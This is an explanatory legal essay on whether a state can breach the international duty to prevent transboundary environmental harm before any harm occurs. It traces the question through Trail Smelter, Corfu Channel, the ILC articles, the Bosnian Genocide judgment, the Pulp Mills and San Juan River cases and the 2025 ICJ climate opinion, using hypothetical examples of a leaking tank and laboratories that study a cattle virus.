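# Whether duties to prevent harm can be broken before any harm occurs: the law on hazardous technologies

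## The duty to prevent harm and the terms of the question

Under international law, every state has a harm prevention duty: it must prevent activities on its territory, or otherwise under its control, from doing significant damage to the environment of other states or of areas beyond national control, such as the high seas. The duty applies to private companies indirectly. A company may run a plant, but the state can license, inspect and close it, and is answerable to its neighbours for how it uses those powers. The duty covers only significant damage because neighbouring states have to tolerate minor harm from each other.

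Few lawyers now doubt that states have a duty to prevent harm, but it is less clear whether a state can break that duty before any harm occurs. The question matters most where harm may happen all at once, as in a reactor accident. It also arises for newer technologies such as solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight away from the earth to cool it) and advanced artificial intelligence.

People often treat four separate questions as one: whether a duty exists now, whether the state has broken it, who may complain, and what the state owes as a result.

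Suppose a company keeps toxic chemicals in a corroding tank beside a river, a few kilometres upstream of a border. The tank has not leaked. The upstream government has known about the corrosion for a year but has not sent an inspector. It very probably has a duty to act already, since the danger is serious and the government knows of it. Whether its inaction is a breach, meaning conduct that does not conform to the duty, depends on whether the duty requires the state to make an effort or to achieve an outcome. If there is a breach, the downstream state is the obvious one to complain, though it still needs a court with power to hear the case. It cannot claim compensation for damage to the river, because none has occurred. It may be able to demand that the upstream state stop neglecting the tank, a remedy called cessation.

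Reparation, by contrast, makes good an injury that a breach has already caused. If the tank bursts and poisons a town's wells, the upstream state might have to pay for new ones. Besides compensation in money, reparation can mean restitution (putting things back as they were) or satisfaction, such as a formal declaration that the state acted unlawfully. Without an injury there is usually nothing to compensate, but the conclusions that there was no breach and that there was no duty each need their own argument.

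### Where the rules come from

The rules on dangerous activities come from several kinds of legal source, which bind states in different ways. Customary law consists of rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it, and it binds all states except those that persistently objected while a rule was forming. A treaty is a written agreement that binds only the states that have joined it. A contentious judgment decides a dispute between states and binds only those states in that case, although later courts tend to follow its reasoning. An advisory opinion is a court's answer to a legal question from a body such as the United Nations General Assembly. It is not binding, but it carries great weight as a statement of the law. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court in The Hague, issues both contentious judgments and advisory opinions, including a 2025 advisory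 opinion on climate change. The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that works for the General Assembly, drafts articles that are not binding in themselves but matter to the extent that states and courts accept them as a record of custom.

One set of the Commission's articles, adopted in 2001, deals with state responsibility, the legal position of a state that has committed a breach. McIntyre (2020) notes in *The Current State of Development of the No Significant Harm Principle* that lawyers generally treat these articles as the most authoritative account of customary law on the subject. Under the articles, an act is wrongful if it is attributable to a state and breaches one of that state's international obligations. Damage is necessary only if the particular obligation requires it, so whether a state can breach the duty to prevent harm before any harm occurs depends on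 the content of that duty.

### Trail Smelter: fumes across a border

The duty to prevent environmental harm goes back to a dispute over a lead and zinc smelter at Trail in British Columbia, about seven miles from the United States. Sulphur dioxide from the smelter drifted down the Columbia River valley and damaged crops and trees in Washington. The United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941) reproduces the agreement between Canada and the United States and both decisions of the arbitral tribunal they set up. Under the agreement, signed in 1935, Canada paid $350,000 for damage before 1932. The tribunal was to decide whether damage had continued since then, whether the smelter should refrain from causing more, what controls it should adopt and what compensation was due.

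In 1938 the tribunal awarded $78,000 for damage to land between January 1932 and October 1937. It then ran a three-year experiment in which scientists studied the valley's winds and adjusted the smelter's output to them. In its final decision in 1941, the tribunal found that the smelter had caused no damage in Washington during those three years. It also stated the rule that made the case famous, that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, so as to cause injury by fumes in another state, where the case is serious and the complaining state proves the injury "by clear and convincing evidence". Canada was responsible in international law for the smelter's conduct, although a private company ran the smelter.

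The tribunal imposed permanent controls despite three years without damage, because it thought damage might otherwise recur. The limits on sulphur changed with the season, the hour, the wind and the turbulence of the air. During the growing season, the smelter had to cut its emissions by four tons of sulphur an hour if the wind was unfavourable and a recorder on the Canadian side of the border showed 0.3 parts per million of sulphur dioxide for two twenty-minute periods in a row. When turbulence was bad, it had to stop emitting sulphur altogether until the readings fell. The tribunal aimed to keep the gas below the level that injures plants, so the smelter could violate the controls without injuring any.

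Under the Trail Smelter award, any later damage would require an indemnity even if the smelter had followed all the controls imposed on it, once the two governments had arranged how to handle such claims. Commentators still argue over whether Canada was paying for a breach or for damage done by a lawful business, and the award gives some support to each reading.

The Trail Smelter award is weaker authority on harm that has never happened. Canada had agreed to the arbitration, and under the 1935 agreement the tribunal could consider future restraint only if it first found damage since 1932. The plant it restrained had a long record of causing damage. Still, some of the precedents the tribunal relied on concerned danger rather than damage. A Swiss court had stopped one canton from using a shooting range that endangered the territory of another. When the first canton planned improvements, the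 court let the shooting resume and held that a demand to remove all danger went too far. The tribunal's standard of clear and convincing evidence echoes a case in which New York tried to stop New Jersey's plans for discharging sewage into New York Bay. The United States Supreme Court refused to intervene because experts disagreed about whether the sewage would foul the water.

### Corfu Channel: a failure to warn

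Eight years later the International Court of Justice considered a state's failure to act. On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. By the British count, 44 men died and 42 were injured. The court's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* (1949) concluded that nobody had proved who laid the mines, so Albania's responsibility depended on what it knew.

The Court refused to presume that Albania knew about the minefield merely because it lay in waters that Albania controlled. But a state that suffers harm can rarely collect evidence inside another state's territory, so the judges allowed the United Kingdom to rely on inference, provided the inference left no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had been watching the channel closely. The nearest mine lay 500 metres from the shore, and experts estimated that laying the field took at least two hours. When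 the experts sent out a small, blacked-out ship on a moonless night, observers on the coast both saw and heard it. The Court inferred from this evidence that Albania must have known about the minefield.

Because Albania knew about the minefield, it had a duty to notify shipping and warn the approaching warships. The International Court of Justice based this duty partly on elementary considerations of humanity and partly on every state's obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate the rights of others. An Albanian lookout had reported the ships almost two hours before the first explosion, but nobody warned them. The Court held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five, according to its summary of the judgment, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), and Albania had to pay compensation.

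The duty to warn clearly existed before anyone was hurt, since a warning after the explosion would have been useless. If the destroyers had passed safely between the mines, Albania would still have failed to warn them. The judges did not have to decide whether that failure alone would have made Albania responsible, because the ships had struck mines.

The United Kingdom lost on a separate point. Three weeks after the explosions, its navy swept the channel for mines against Albania's wishes. The Court found that the sweep violated Albanian sovereignty and gave satisfaction by declaring so, without ordering payment. This does not settle the matter for dangerous activities, because a state breaks the rule against entering foreign waters without permission by the entry itself, whereas the harm prevention duty is aimed at avoiding an event that may never happen.

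### Stockholm and Rio: from fumes to the whole environment

After Trail Smelter, which concerned fumes, and Corfu Channel, which concerned mines, states put the idea in general terms at a conference in Stockholm. Principle 21 of the United Nations (1972) Declaration on the Human Environment recognises states' sovereign right to exploit their own resources, but also their responsibility to "ensure" that nothing done under their jurisdiction or control damages the environment of another country or of places outside every state's jurisdiction. Principle 2 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) repeats this almost word for word. The only change is that states may follow their own "developmental" policies as well as their environmental ones.

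Neither declaration is formally binding. Handl (2012), in *Declaration of the United Nations Conference on the Human Environment (Stockholm Declaration)*, recalls that some countries at Stockholm questioned whether the responsibility was already customary law. He considers the question settled and points to the International Court of Justice, which endorsed the rule in a 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons and a 2010 judgment on pulp mills beside the River Uruguay.

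In Handl's account, the 2010 judgment confirmed that the responsibility to "ensure" that no damage occurs is a duty of due diligence, the care that a state must take in the circumstances, although read literally it sounds like a guarantee. The idea is older than environmental law. McIntyre traces it to the duty to protect foreigners from private violence, under which a state was not responsible for what individuals did if it used reasonable diligence to prevent it. In the case of the corroding tank, due diligence would mean having safety rules for chemical stores, inspecting the stores and ordering repairs. A government that did all of this would have kept its duty even if an earthquake split the tank. The law expects more care when the risk is greater and when the state is able to do more.

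The Rio text is much firmer than the Stockholm text about steps to take in advance. After Brazil objected, the drafters at Stockholm dropped a principle on informing other states beforehand and referred the matter to the General Assembly. Twenty years later, Rio Principle 17 called for an environmental impact assessment, a study of the harm a project may cause, made before the project begins. Before approving a dam on a shared river, for instance, a government would study how the dam might change the flow and the fish stocks downstream. Principle 19 adds that states must notify neighbours who may be affected and consult them early. Handl regards assessment, notification and consultation as customary obligations today. A state can fail to meet any of them long before a project harms anyone.

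Although the duty to prevent harm is widely accepted, McIntyre reports that formal findings of responsibility are rare, even for shared rivers, where harm tends to show quickly and its origin is fairly easy to trace. He attributes this to uncertainty about what due diligence requires in practice, which leads governments to negotiate settlements or use other procedures. The scarcity of judgments is therefore poor evidence either that states comply or that the duty is empty.

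### Why prevention and compensation went separate ways

In Principle 22, which receives less attention than Principle 21, states promised to develop the law on liability and compensation for victims of cross-border pollution. They repeated the promise at Rio, this time pledging to act in a "more determined manner", which suggests they had made little progress in between.

The International Law Commission addressed the periods before and after harm in separate texts, both concerning activities that international law does not prohibit, such as running a refinery or a nuclear plant. *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) deals with the period before any harm. It covers activities that carry a risk of significant harm across a border, with risk defined by likelihood and severity together. The commentary explains that prevention is preferable because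 compensation "often cannot restore" the situation that existed before an accident. Money cannot reverse a death, for example, or the extinction of a species.

But accidents may happen even when a state has met all its preventive obligations, as the International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006) recognize. Such a state has committed no breach, so the law of state responsibility gives the victims no remedy. The 2006 principles are meant to provide them with prompt and adequate compensation. The operator of the activity would normally pay, without proof of fault, and other funds could help if the operator's money ran out. In the Commission's view, states themselves have accepted liability without a breach essentially only for activities in outer space.

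The two texts also differ in legal weight. The Commission presented the 2006 principles as non-binding and did not try to say which of them reflected customary law. In the same document, it quotes the legal scholars Patricia Birnie and Alan Boyle, who saw ample authority for treating provisions of the prevention articles as existing law. The operator's duty to pay does not release the state from its own duties to require prior authorisation for hazardous activities, use impact assessments and monitor the effects.

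A state that fails in those duties can incur responsibility even if the activity remains lawful. The 2001 commentary says that a state likely to suffer harm may demand that the other state comply with its preventive obligations and may help design the system for managing the risk, but it has no right to veto the project. On this view, the country downstream of the corroding tank could insist on inspections and repairs before the tank leaked, but it could not use the articles to force the chemical plant to close.

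## When a duty of prevention is broken: conduct, result and event

How the law frames a duty of prevention determines when a state breaches it. A state meets an obligation of conduct by making the required effort, even if harm follows. An obligation of result requires the state to achieve a stated outcome, and effort alone is not enough. A state breaches an obligation to prevent an event only if the event occurs.

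### Two laboratories

Suppose State A and State B each license a laboratory that studies a cattle virus near a border. Both laboratories have the same air filters, which do not seal properly. In January, inspectors in each country report the fault to their ministry. Neither ministry acts, although a reasonable one would have ordered repairs by the end of February. In June, a power cut hits State A's laboratory, and the virus escapes and kills cattle in the neighbouring country. State B's laboratory has no power cut and closes in December without the virus ever escaping.

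We can add State C, which met its duty. Its ministry replaced the filters in February and inspected the whole building. In June a pipe burst because of a flaw that no inspection could have found, and the virus crossed the border.

| What the law requires | State A (careless, leak) | State B (careless, no leak) | State C (careful, leak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct: take reasonable care over containment | Breach from the end of February | Breach from the end of February | No breach |
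| Result: sealed filters by 1 March | Breach from 1 March | Breach from 1 March | No breach |
| Result: no virus crosses the border | Breach from June | No breach | Breach from June |
| Event: take reasonable care to prevent an escape, with breach only if one occurs | Breach from June | No breach | No breach |

Under an obligation of conduct, State A and State B are in the same position because their ministries behaved in the same way. The leak affects only what State A owes, since its neighbour has lost cattle and State B's neighbour has not. An obligation of result can also be broken without harm if the required result is a safety measure, such as a sealed filter. State B avoids breach only if the law makes breach depend on the escape itself, and then only because its electricity supply did not fail.

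### Draft article 23 and the rule that survived it

These terms have changed meaning, which explains part of the present confusion. Roberto Ago, who designed the basic structure of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, used them differently in the 1970s, as Longobardo explains in *Is the Duty to Prevent Genocide an Obligation of Result*. For Ago, an obligation of conduct required a particular course of action, and a state broke it by doing anything else. An obligation of result left the state free to choose its means, and the state broke it if the result did not follow. In draft article 23 (1978), Ago treated duties of prevention as obligations of result, the required result being that the event did not happen. On that view, a state whose laboratory has not leaked has so far met its obligation, so it makes sense to wait for a leak before finding a breach.

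International courts later borrowed a different usage from the domestic law of continental European countries. An obligation of conduct now means a duty to make one's best efforts. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea described it in 2011 as a duty to use adequate means and do the utmost to obtain the result. Most lawyers today would therefore call a duty of prevention an obligation of conduct, whereas Ago called it an obligation of result.

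The Commission dropped Ago's classification in 1999 because it concerned the structure of the duties themselves, and the articles were supposed to contain only secondary rules. Primary rules set out what states must do, while secondary rules govern what follows when a state fails to do it.

Under article 14(3) of the final articles, the breach of a duty to prevent a given event occurs "when the event occurs" and lasts as long as the event continues and remains contrary to the duty. Gattini (2007), in *Breach of the Obligation to Prevent and Reparation Thereof*, notes that draft article 26 already had the same wording. So the Commission kept this timing rule but removed the provision that had explained which duties it was for.

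The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012) reprints the articles with the Commission's commentary. The Commission wrote that states usually have to take all reasonable or necessary measures to prevent the event, without guaranteeing that it will not happen, which is a duty of effort. Yet under article 14(3) the breach dates from the event, and the commentary does not explain why a state that fails to take those measures is not in breach until then.

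### The Bosnian Genocide judgment

The strongest judicial authority for the view that a duty of prevention is broken only once harm occurs is a case about genocide. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed over 7,000 Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention*, 2007). Bosnia had sued Serbia under the Genocide Convention, a 1948 treaty in which states undertake to prevent and punish genocide. The International Court of Justice did not attribute the killings to Serbia, and it found too little evidence of what Serbia knew to make it an accomplice. But it held that Serbia had violated its duty to prevent the genocide, according to its press release on the judgment, *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2007).

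The Court began by calling the duty one of conduct. A state must use all the means reasonably available to it to prevent genocide, but it does not have to succeed. It becomes responsible if it manifestly fails to take measures within its power that might have helped. How much it must do depends on its capacity to influence the people likely to commit genocide, which varies with its distance from the scene and its political and other links to them. It cannot excuse itself by proving that its own efforts would have failed, because several states acting together might have succeeded.

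The Court held that the duty to act arises as soon as a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. It thought it would be absurd for a duty to prevent genocide to begin only with the killing. But it also held that a state that could have acted and did not "cannot be held responsible a posteriori" (after the fact) unless someone commits genocide or a related act that the Convention bans, such as an attempt or a conspiracy. For this the Court relied on article 14(3), which it called a general rule of the law of state responsibility.

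In April 1993 the Court ordered Serbia (then part of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia) to take all measures within its power to prevent genocide in Bosnia. The killings at Srebrenica took place essentially between 13 and 16 July 1995. Under the Court's rule, Serbia therefore had a duty for more than two years before its failure to prevent those killings could amount to a breach.

### The argument for waiting

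Applied to State B's laboratory, the argument for waiting until harm occurs has five steps.

1. The harm prevention duty requires a state to prevent an event, namely significant harm to another state.
2. A state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs.
3. A state bears responsibility only if it has committed a breach.
4. State B's laboratory has harmed no other state.
5. State B has therefore committed no breach and bears no responsibility, however careless its ministry was.

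Under this argument, State B still has a duty to repair the filters. Its neighbour could therefore insist on the repairs in March, but could not treat State B as a wrongdoer.

The third step is undisputed, and the fourth is a fact of the example. The second rests on article 14(3) and the Bosnian Genocide judgment, and it also fits a wider reluctance to find breaches in advance. In a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia, the International Court of Justice found that Czechoslovakia committed no breach while it built works on its own territory from November 1991 to October 1992 to divert the Danube. The breach occurred only when it diverted the river, because until then it could have abandoned the works if the two sides had reached agreement. The Commission adds, in the United Nations collection, that some national laws recognise "anticipatory breach", which lets one party to a contract sue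 as soon as the other definitively refuses to perform. International law appears to have no equivalent, although a state that repudiates a treaty may commit a material breach before its performance falls due.

Neither comparison quite fits the laboratories. Czechoslovakia had a duty not to divert the river, and it did not divert it until October 1992. If State B has a duty to take reasonable care, it had to perform that duty in February and did not, so its neighbour would be complaining about a failure that had already happened. The outcome then depends on the first step, and on whether "preventing an event" accurately describes what State B has to do.

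### Can a duty of effort wait for harm?

The main objection to the Court's reasoning is that a state breaks a duty of effort by not making the effort. Gattini reports the French lawyer Pierre-Marie Dupuy's view that the breach of such a duty should be judged only by what the state did, whether or not it achieved the result. Longobardo cites Milanovic, who found the Court's position a slight but perhaps unavoidable contradiction. Forlati (2011), in *The Legal Obligation to Prevent Genocide*, thinks it unreasonable to rule out a state's responsibility when no genocide occurs, at least where its failure to act is flagrant.

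Gattini's example is a genocide that other countries stop at the last moment. A state that manifestly failed to do its part would escape responsibility because others acted. The same could happen at State B's laboratory if a technician noticed the bad filters and sealed them herself with tape. Her ministry would have done no more than before, but on the Court's view it would have avoided a breach.

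In the Court's defence, Gattini observes that a genocide stopped just before it happens will usually have involved an attempt or a conspiracy. The Convention bans both, so a state may be responsible on that ground instead. This makes the Court's rule less harsh in cases of genocide, but not in the laboratory case, because nobody at State B's ministry conspired or attempted to release a virus, and international law has no offence that covers near-accidents.

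In the Bosnian case, the judges found no proven causal link between Serbia's failure and the losses from the massacre. They gave Bosnia a declaration instead of compensation, though Bosnia had in any case withdrawn its request for money on this point. The Court also held that Serbia could not be in breach until the massacre happened. If the failure was wrongful even though it had no proven effect on the massacre, it is hard to see why the massacre had to happen first. Gattini suspects that the Court's view of when the breach occurred partly explains its trouble with causation and reparation.

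A failure to prevent harm can be judged even if the harm never happens, because due diligence depends on what a state knew, or should have known, at the time. State B's ministry had the inspectors' report in January, and eleven months without a leak did not make the filters safer. A defender of the Court might object that such a judgment would be unfair. Forlati, although a critic of the Court's judgment, accepts that clear warning signs may lead to something less serious than genocide, or that matters may improve without help from a state that stood by. A government that did nothing may therefore have judged the situation correctly. But hindsight can also distort a judgment made after a disaster, because judges who know that a laboratory leaked may think the danger was more obvious than it was.

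The need for certainty is a better reason to wait for an event before finding a breach. The date of a leak is easy to establish, but it is rarely obvious when neglect began. State B might have been in breach at the end of February, or in April, or only after a second warning. If a breach did not require an event, governments might not know when they were in breach, and neighbours could turn every late inspection into an international dispute. Still, requiring harm is a drastic way to deal with this uncertainty. The Court already limits responsibility to states that manifestly failed to act, and Forlati's proposal covers only flagrant omissions. A court could decline to find a breach where a delay is doubtful and still find one where a ministry ignored a written warning for eleven months.

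States are also free to choose their own means of prevention. State B might have meant to replace the filters in April, close the laboratory, or keep the virus out of it. An early finding of breach could let a neighbour set the timetable for State B's choice among reasonable measures. This reply has some force in February but much less by November, because a state that may choose between new filters and a locked freezer still cannot do nothing and claim to be making an effort.

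These replies justify caution about finding a breach before harm, but they do not explain why harm should always be necessary. Longobardo (2019), in *L'obbligo di prevenzione del genocidio*, considers two other roles the genocide could play in the Court's reasoning. It could be part of the duty itself, but then the duty would no longer be purely one of conduct. James Crawford, the special rapporteur who oversaw the final version of the Commission's articles, supported the Court's conclusion, but in Longobardo's account he had to give up the idea of a duty of diligent conduct to do so. Alternatively, a special rule of state responsibility could require the event to occur. In his shorter piece, Longobardo doubts that custom supports such a rule and points out that it would add a third condition to the two in article 2 (attribution and breach).

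In Longobardo's view, the genocide matters only because it gives another state a reason to sue, which would explain why there is little state practice on failures to prevent genocides that did not happen. This is a plausible account of how governments behave, but it does not fit the judgment, because the Court expressly excluded responsibility where no banned act takes place. Longobardo has given a good reason to think that the Court was wrong, and courts dealing with other treaties or with custom may adopt his reasoning, but the 2007 judgment is still against him on the Genocide Convention itself.

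### What article 14(3) leaves open

The Bosnian Genocide judgment concerned one treaty, and the Court expressly declined to decide whether states have a general duty to prevent others from breaking international law. The judgment's conclusion can be extended to laboratories and chemical plants only if article 14(3) covers the duty to prevent harm. The article covers only duties that require a state "to prevent a given event", and it does not establish whether the duty to prevent harm is one of them.

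The rule that damage is necessary for a breach only where the particular duty requires it comes from the Commission's commentary on article 2, in the United Nations collection. For example, if a treaty obliges states to enact a uniform law, a state that fails to enact it is in breach, and no other state has to show a loss. According to the commentary, whether a state breaches a duty as soon as it fails to act, or only when some further event follows, "cannot be determined in the abstract" and depends on what the duty requires.

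The tribunal in *Biwater Gauff v. Tanzania* applied this reasoning in 2008. Citing the commentary on article 2, it held that under the investment treaty in question, an investor need not prove economic loss to complain of expropriation, the taking of its property by a state. An investor without a quantifiable loss might still obtain a declaration or an order to stop. The case was not about environmental law, but it separates breach from damage in the same way as the example of the two laboratories.

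A similar question arises when a state passes a law that conflicts with its international duties. Sometimes the state is in breach as soon as it passes the law. In other cases, particularly where officials could apply the law without violating those duties, there is no breach until they apply it in a way that does. The Commission declined to lay down a general rule here too. A permit for an unsafe laboratory raises the same question, since the relevant duty may forbid the permit itself or only what later goes wrong under it.

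Classifying a duty as one of conduct or of result does not always settle a case. An Italian court sentenced a man named Colozza to six years in prison after a trial he had not actually been notified of, and he could not contest the conviction afterwards. The European Court of Human Rights held in 1985 that the right to a fair trial imposed an obligation of result on Italy, but still examined what more Italy could have done to make the right effective. The International Law Commission concluded that the distinction between conduct and result may help to establish when a breach occurred but did not decide that case.

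The Commission's own remarks about the environment can be read either way. It illustrated article 14(3) with the duty to prevent cross-border air pollution in the Trail Smelter dispute, which suggests that it thought of environmental harm as an event to be prevented. But it wrote that the breach lasted for as long as the pollution "continued to be emitted", and emission happens at the smelter, under the control of the state that licenses it. The dispute also involved proven damage to crops and trees, so the example does not show what the Commission would have said about a dangerous smelter that had caused no harm.

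The wording of the harm prevention duty does not settle the question either. The Stockholm and Rio declarations require states to "ensure" that no damage occurs, and read literally, State B has kept that duty. Courts now understand those words as a duty to act with due diligence, which State B broke at the end of February unless custom also requires that harm follow. Such a requirement would be found in environmental law itself, above all in the International Court of Justice's judgment on the River Uruguay pulp mills, its 2015 judgment in the dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, and its 2025 climate opinion.

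## Breach without damage in international environmental cases

The International Court of Justice has twice found that a state broke an environmental duty although nobody had proved significant harm. Both times the duty was procedural, meaning that it required a step such as assessing a risk or notifying or consulting a neighbour. In the same judgments, the Court rejected claims that the state had also broken its duty to prevent harm. Those claims may have failed because the states had taken enough care, which would leave room for a breach without harm. But if they failed because there was no harm, then State B did not break the duty when its ministry ignored faulty filters for eleven months, because nothing leaked.

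### Pulp mills on the River Uruguay

The River Uruguay forms part of the border between Argentina and Uruguay. Under a 1975 treaty, each country must inform a joint river commission before going ahead with works that might affect the river. In 2003 and 2005 Uruguay gave initial permits for two paper-pulp mills on its side of the river. Only one opened there, in November 2007. Argentina had sued in 2006, claiming that Uruguay had broken both its procedural duties and its duties to protect the river. It asked the Court to make Uruguay dismantle the mill.

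In 2010 the Court agreed with Argentina that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties by issuing the initial permits before informing the commission and by authorising construction before the period for negotiations ended. These breaches did not depend on how clean the mill turned out to be. The legal scholar Jutta Brunnée, in *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law*, concludes that procedural duties exist separately, so a state can violate them even if significant harm never follows.

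The Court rejected Argentina's substantive claims about the river because it saw no conclusive evidence that Uruguay had failed to act with due diligence, or that the mill's effluent had harmed the water or its wildlife. It declared that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties and treated that declaration as sufficient satisfaction. It would not order Uruguay to dismantle the mill for a procedural breach alone, so the mill stayed open.

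The Court rejected Argentina's further argument that a state that breaks its procedural duties automatically breaks its duty to protect the river. Yet elsewhere in the judgment it wrote that a party would not have exercised due diligence if it had failed to assess the possible effects of a potentially harmful project. On that view, failing to make an assessment is itself a failure of prevention, whether or not the river is harmed. Brunnée finds the judgment ambiguous, partly because the Court was interpreting the 1975 treaty, rather than customary law, when it rejected Argentina's argument.

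The Pulp Mills judgment is weak authority for the view that a breach always requires harm. If the judges had held that view, they could have stopped once they found no proof of damage to the river. They also considered whether Uruguay had been careful, and found no proof that it had been careless. They therefore never had to decide whether a careless state is in breach when the river is undamaged.

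### Nicaragua's dredging and Costa Rica's road

The San Juan River runs along part of the border between Nicaragua and Costa Rica, and its waters belong to Nicaragua. In 2010 Costa Rica sued Nicaragua over several activities, including a programme to dredge the river. A year later Nicaragua sued Costa Rica over a road it was building along the bank. The Court joined the two cases and decided them in December 2015.

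Under the judgment, a state planning an activity must first find out whether that activity risks causing significant harm across the border. If it does, the state must carry out an environmental impact assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state may have to notify its neighbour and consult it in good faith.

The Court found that Nicaragua's dredging carried no such risk. Nicaragua therefore had no duty to carry out an assessment, or to notify or consult Costa Rica. Costa Rica had also not shown that the dredging caused significant harm, and its claim about the dredging failed. It did win a right to compensation on another ground, because Nicaragua had violated its sovereignty by digging channels on Costa Rican territory.

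Costa Rica's road was about 160 kilometres long, and more than 100 kilometres of it followed the river. The Court held that a project of this kind did carry a risk of significant harm and that Costa Rica should have assessed it before construction. Costa Rica argued that its dispute with Nicaragua had created an emergency, and it pointed to studies done after work began. The Court found no emergency that would excuse Costa Rica and held that an assessment has to come before the project. Costa Rica was therefore in breach once it started building, whatever happened to the river afterwards.

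Nicaragua also claimed that soil washing off the road had damaged the river. The Court accepted that some soil had reached the water, but on the experts' figures it made up at most 2 per cent of the river's sediment. The Court found no breach of the harm prevention duty because Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. But it declared that Costa Rica had wrongly failed to carry out an assessment, and again treated the declaration as satisfaction. It refused compensation and an order to restore the land because Nicaragua had not established an injury for either remedy to repair.

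The road decision is harder than Pulp Mills to reconcile with a duty of effort. The judges found that Costa Rica had skipped a basic precaution on a project they considered risky, but they still dismissed the harm claim because the river had not been damaged enough.

The Court also saw no need to decide whether Costa Rica should have notified or consulted Nicaragua, because Costa Rica had not carried out an assessment. Brunnée considers two explanations. The judges may have thought that these duties begin only once an assessment has revealed a risk, or that the missing assessment already proved a lack of diligence. She finds the first more plausible, because the Court drew on the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention, which set out the steps in that order. If she is right, a state that fails to assess a risk cannot breach the duty to notify its neighbour of it.

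The 2015 approach also leaves a gap between the procedural duties and the duty not to cause harm. Suppose State B's ministry had studied its laboratory in January, told the neighbouring government about the faulty filters, consulted it for months and then left the filters as they were. State B would have performed every procedural duty and, if no virus escaped, caused no harm. It would be hard to identify any duty that it had broken, although it had done nothing to make the laboratory safer.

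### Judges Donoghue and Dugard on the duty to assess

Judge Joan Donoghue, one of two judges who wrote separately about the split between procedure and substance, did not find the distinction useful. Brunnée quotes her view that a state failing to exercise due diligence while planning a project can incur responsibility "even in the absence of material damage" to its neighbours. The duty of diligence continues through every later phase of the project. Donoghue doubted that customary international law contains a separate rule requiring an environmental impact assessment. In 2010 the Court had described such a requirement as part of "general international law". She took this to mean that due diligence may call for an assessment.

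Judge John Dugard, whom Costa Rica had chosen to sit in the case, thought that custom does contain a separate rule on assessment. He worried that if the duty to assess came only from due diligence, a state that had skipped the assessment could argue at trial that it had never had a duty of diligence, because nobody had proved any harm. Dugard thought the majority had taken this backward-looking approach. A separate rule would avoid the problem because it applies as soon as there is a risk of significant harm, and a risk is easier to show than the harm itself.

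Dugard's worry does not follow from Donoghue's position, because she would judge a government's diligence at the planning stage by what it knew or should have found out then. But Dugard had a point about how courts behave, since the majority had just relied on the state of the river to dismiss a claim about prevention. His rule would also be easy to apply, because a court would only have to check whether an assessment was done before construction. If assessment is only one way of being diligent, a government can reply that it took other precautions that were equally good.

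Still, a separate rule on assessment would not cover State B if it assessed its laboratory and then did nothing. Only a duty to take care throughout the project covers that case. On whether a state can break the harm prevention duty without causing harm, Donoghue's opinion therefore goes further than Dugard's proposed rule.

Both judges complained that the majority had not clearly distinguished the duty to prevent harm from the duty not to cause it. Brunnée makes the same distinction and accepts that a state cannot break a duty not to cause harm merely by being careless. But she objects that the Court treated missing precautions only as a matter of procedure, and so overlooked the broader duty to take precautions. International environmental lawyers had commonly thought that a state that broke its procedural duties also broke its duty to prevent harm, even if no harm resulted.

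Brunnée sees value in procedural duties. It is easier to prove that a government never carried out an assessment than that its factory damaged a distant coast, and a government that loses on procedure may correct its conduct. She suggests that states worried about greenhouse gases might rely on these duties instead of trying to prove that one country's emissions had raised sea levels.

In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea had already described a failure of diligence without mentioning harm. In an opinion on states that sponsor companies mining the deep seabed, it concluded that such a state would not meet its duty of due diligence if it disregarded plausible indications of potential risks. The International Court of Justice did not engage with this opinion in 2015, but it adopted the same idea in its 2025 opinion on climate change.

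### The 2025 climate opinion

In March 2023 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what duties states have to protect the climate system from greenhouse gases, and what legal consequences follow for states that have caused it significant harm. The Court answered on 23 July 2025, and its judges were unanimous on every point in the final ruling. The full text is in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025).

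The passages that matter for breach without harm are scattered through the opinion, and their position affects what they can prove.

| Paragraph | Part of the opinion | What the Court wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 274 | Content of the duty: risk | The duty to prevent arises when there is a risk of significant harm |
| 289 | Content of the duty: due diligence | The duty has substantive and procedural elements, and states exercise due diligence through both |
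| 427 | State responsibility: attribution | A failure to take appropriate action to protect the climate system may be a wrongful act |
| 433 | State responsibility: causation | The rule applies "whether that act causes harm or not" |
| 445 | Consequences of a wrongful act | Duties of cessation and non-repetition "apply irrespective of the existence of harm" |

Brunnée thinks these passages settle the matter. In *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025), she argues that the 2010 and 2015 judgments had appeared to make harm a condition of breach, and that the Court "could not have been more explicit" in removing that condition.

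1. The harm prevention duty arises when there is a risk of significant harm, so harm is not part of the duty itself.
2. A state performs the duty by exercising due diligence, which means taking both substantive precautions and procedural steps.
3. A state that does not take measures in proportion to the risk has therefore failed to perform the duty.
4. That failure can be wrongful whether or not it causes harm.
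5. Other states can therefore demand that the careless state stop the breach and not repeat it. They need to prove harm only if they want compensation for it.

The second step repairs the split that Brunnée had criticised. If procedural steps are part of due diligence, a state that fails to assess a serious risk may break the harm prevention duty as well as the separate duty to assess. Brunnée cites paragraph 295 for the same point. That paragraph opens the passage on risk assessment and environmental impact assessment, which is part of the Court's account of what due diligence requires. On this approach, Nicaragua could have argued that Costa Rica broke the harm prevention duty by building the road without an assessment.

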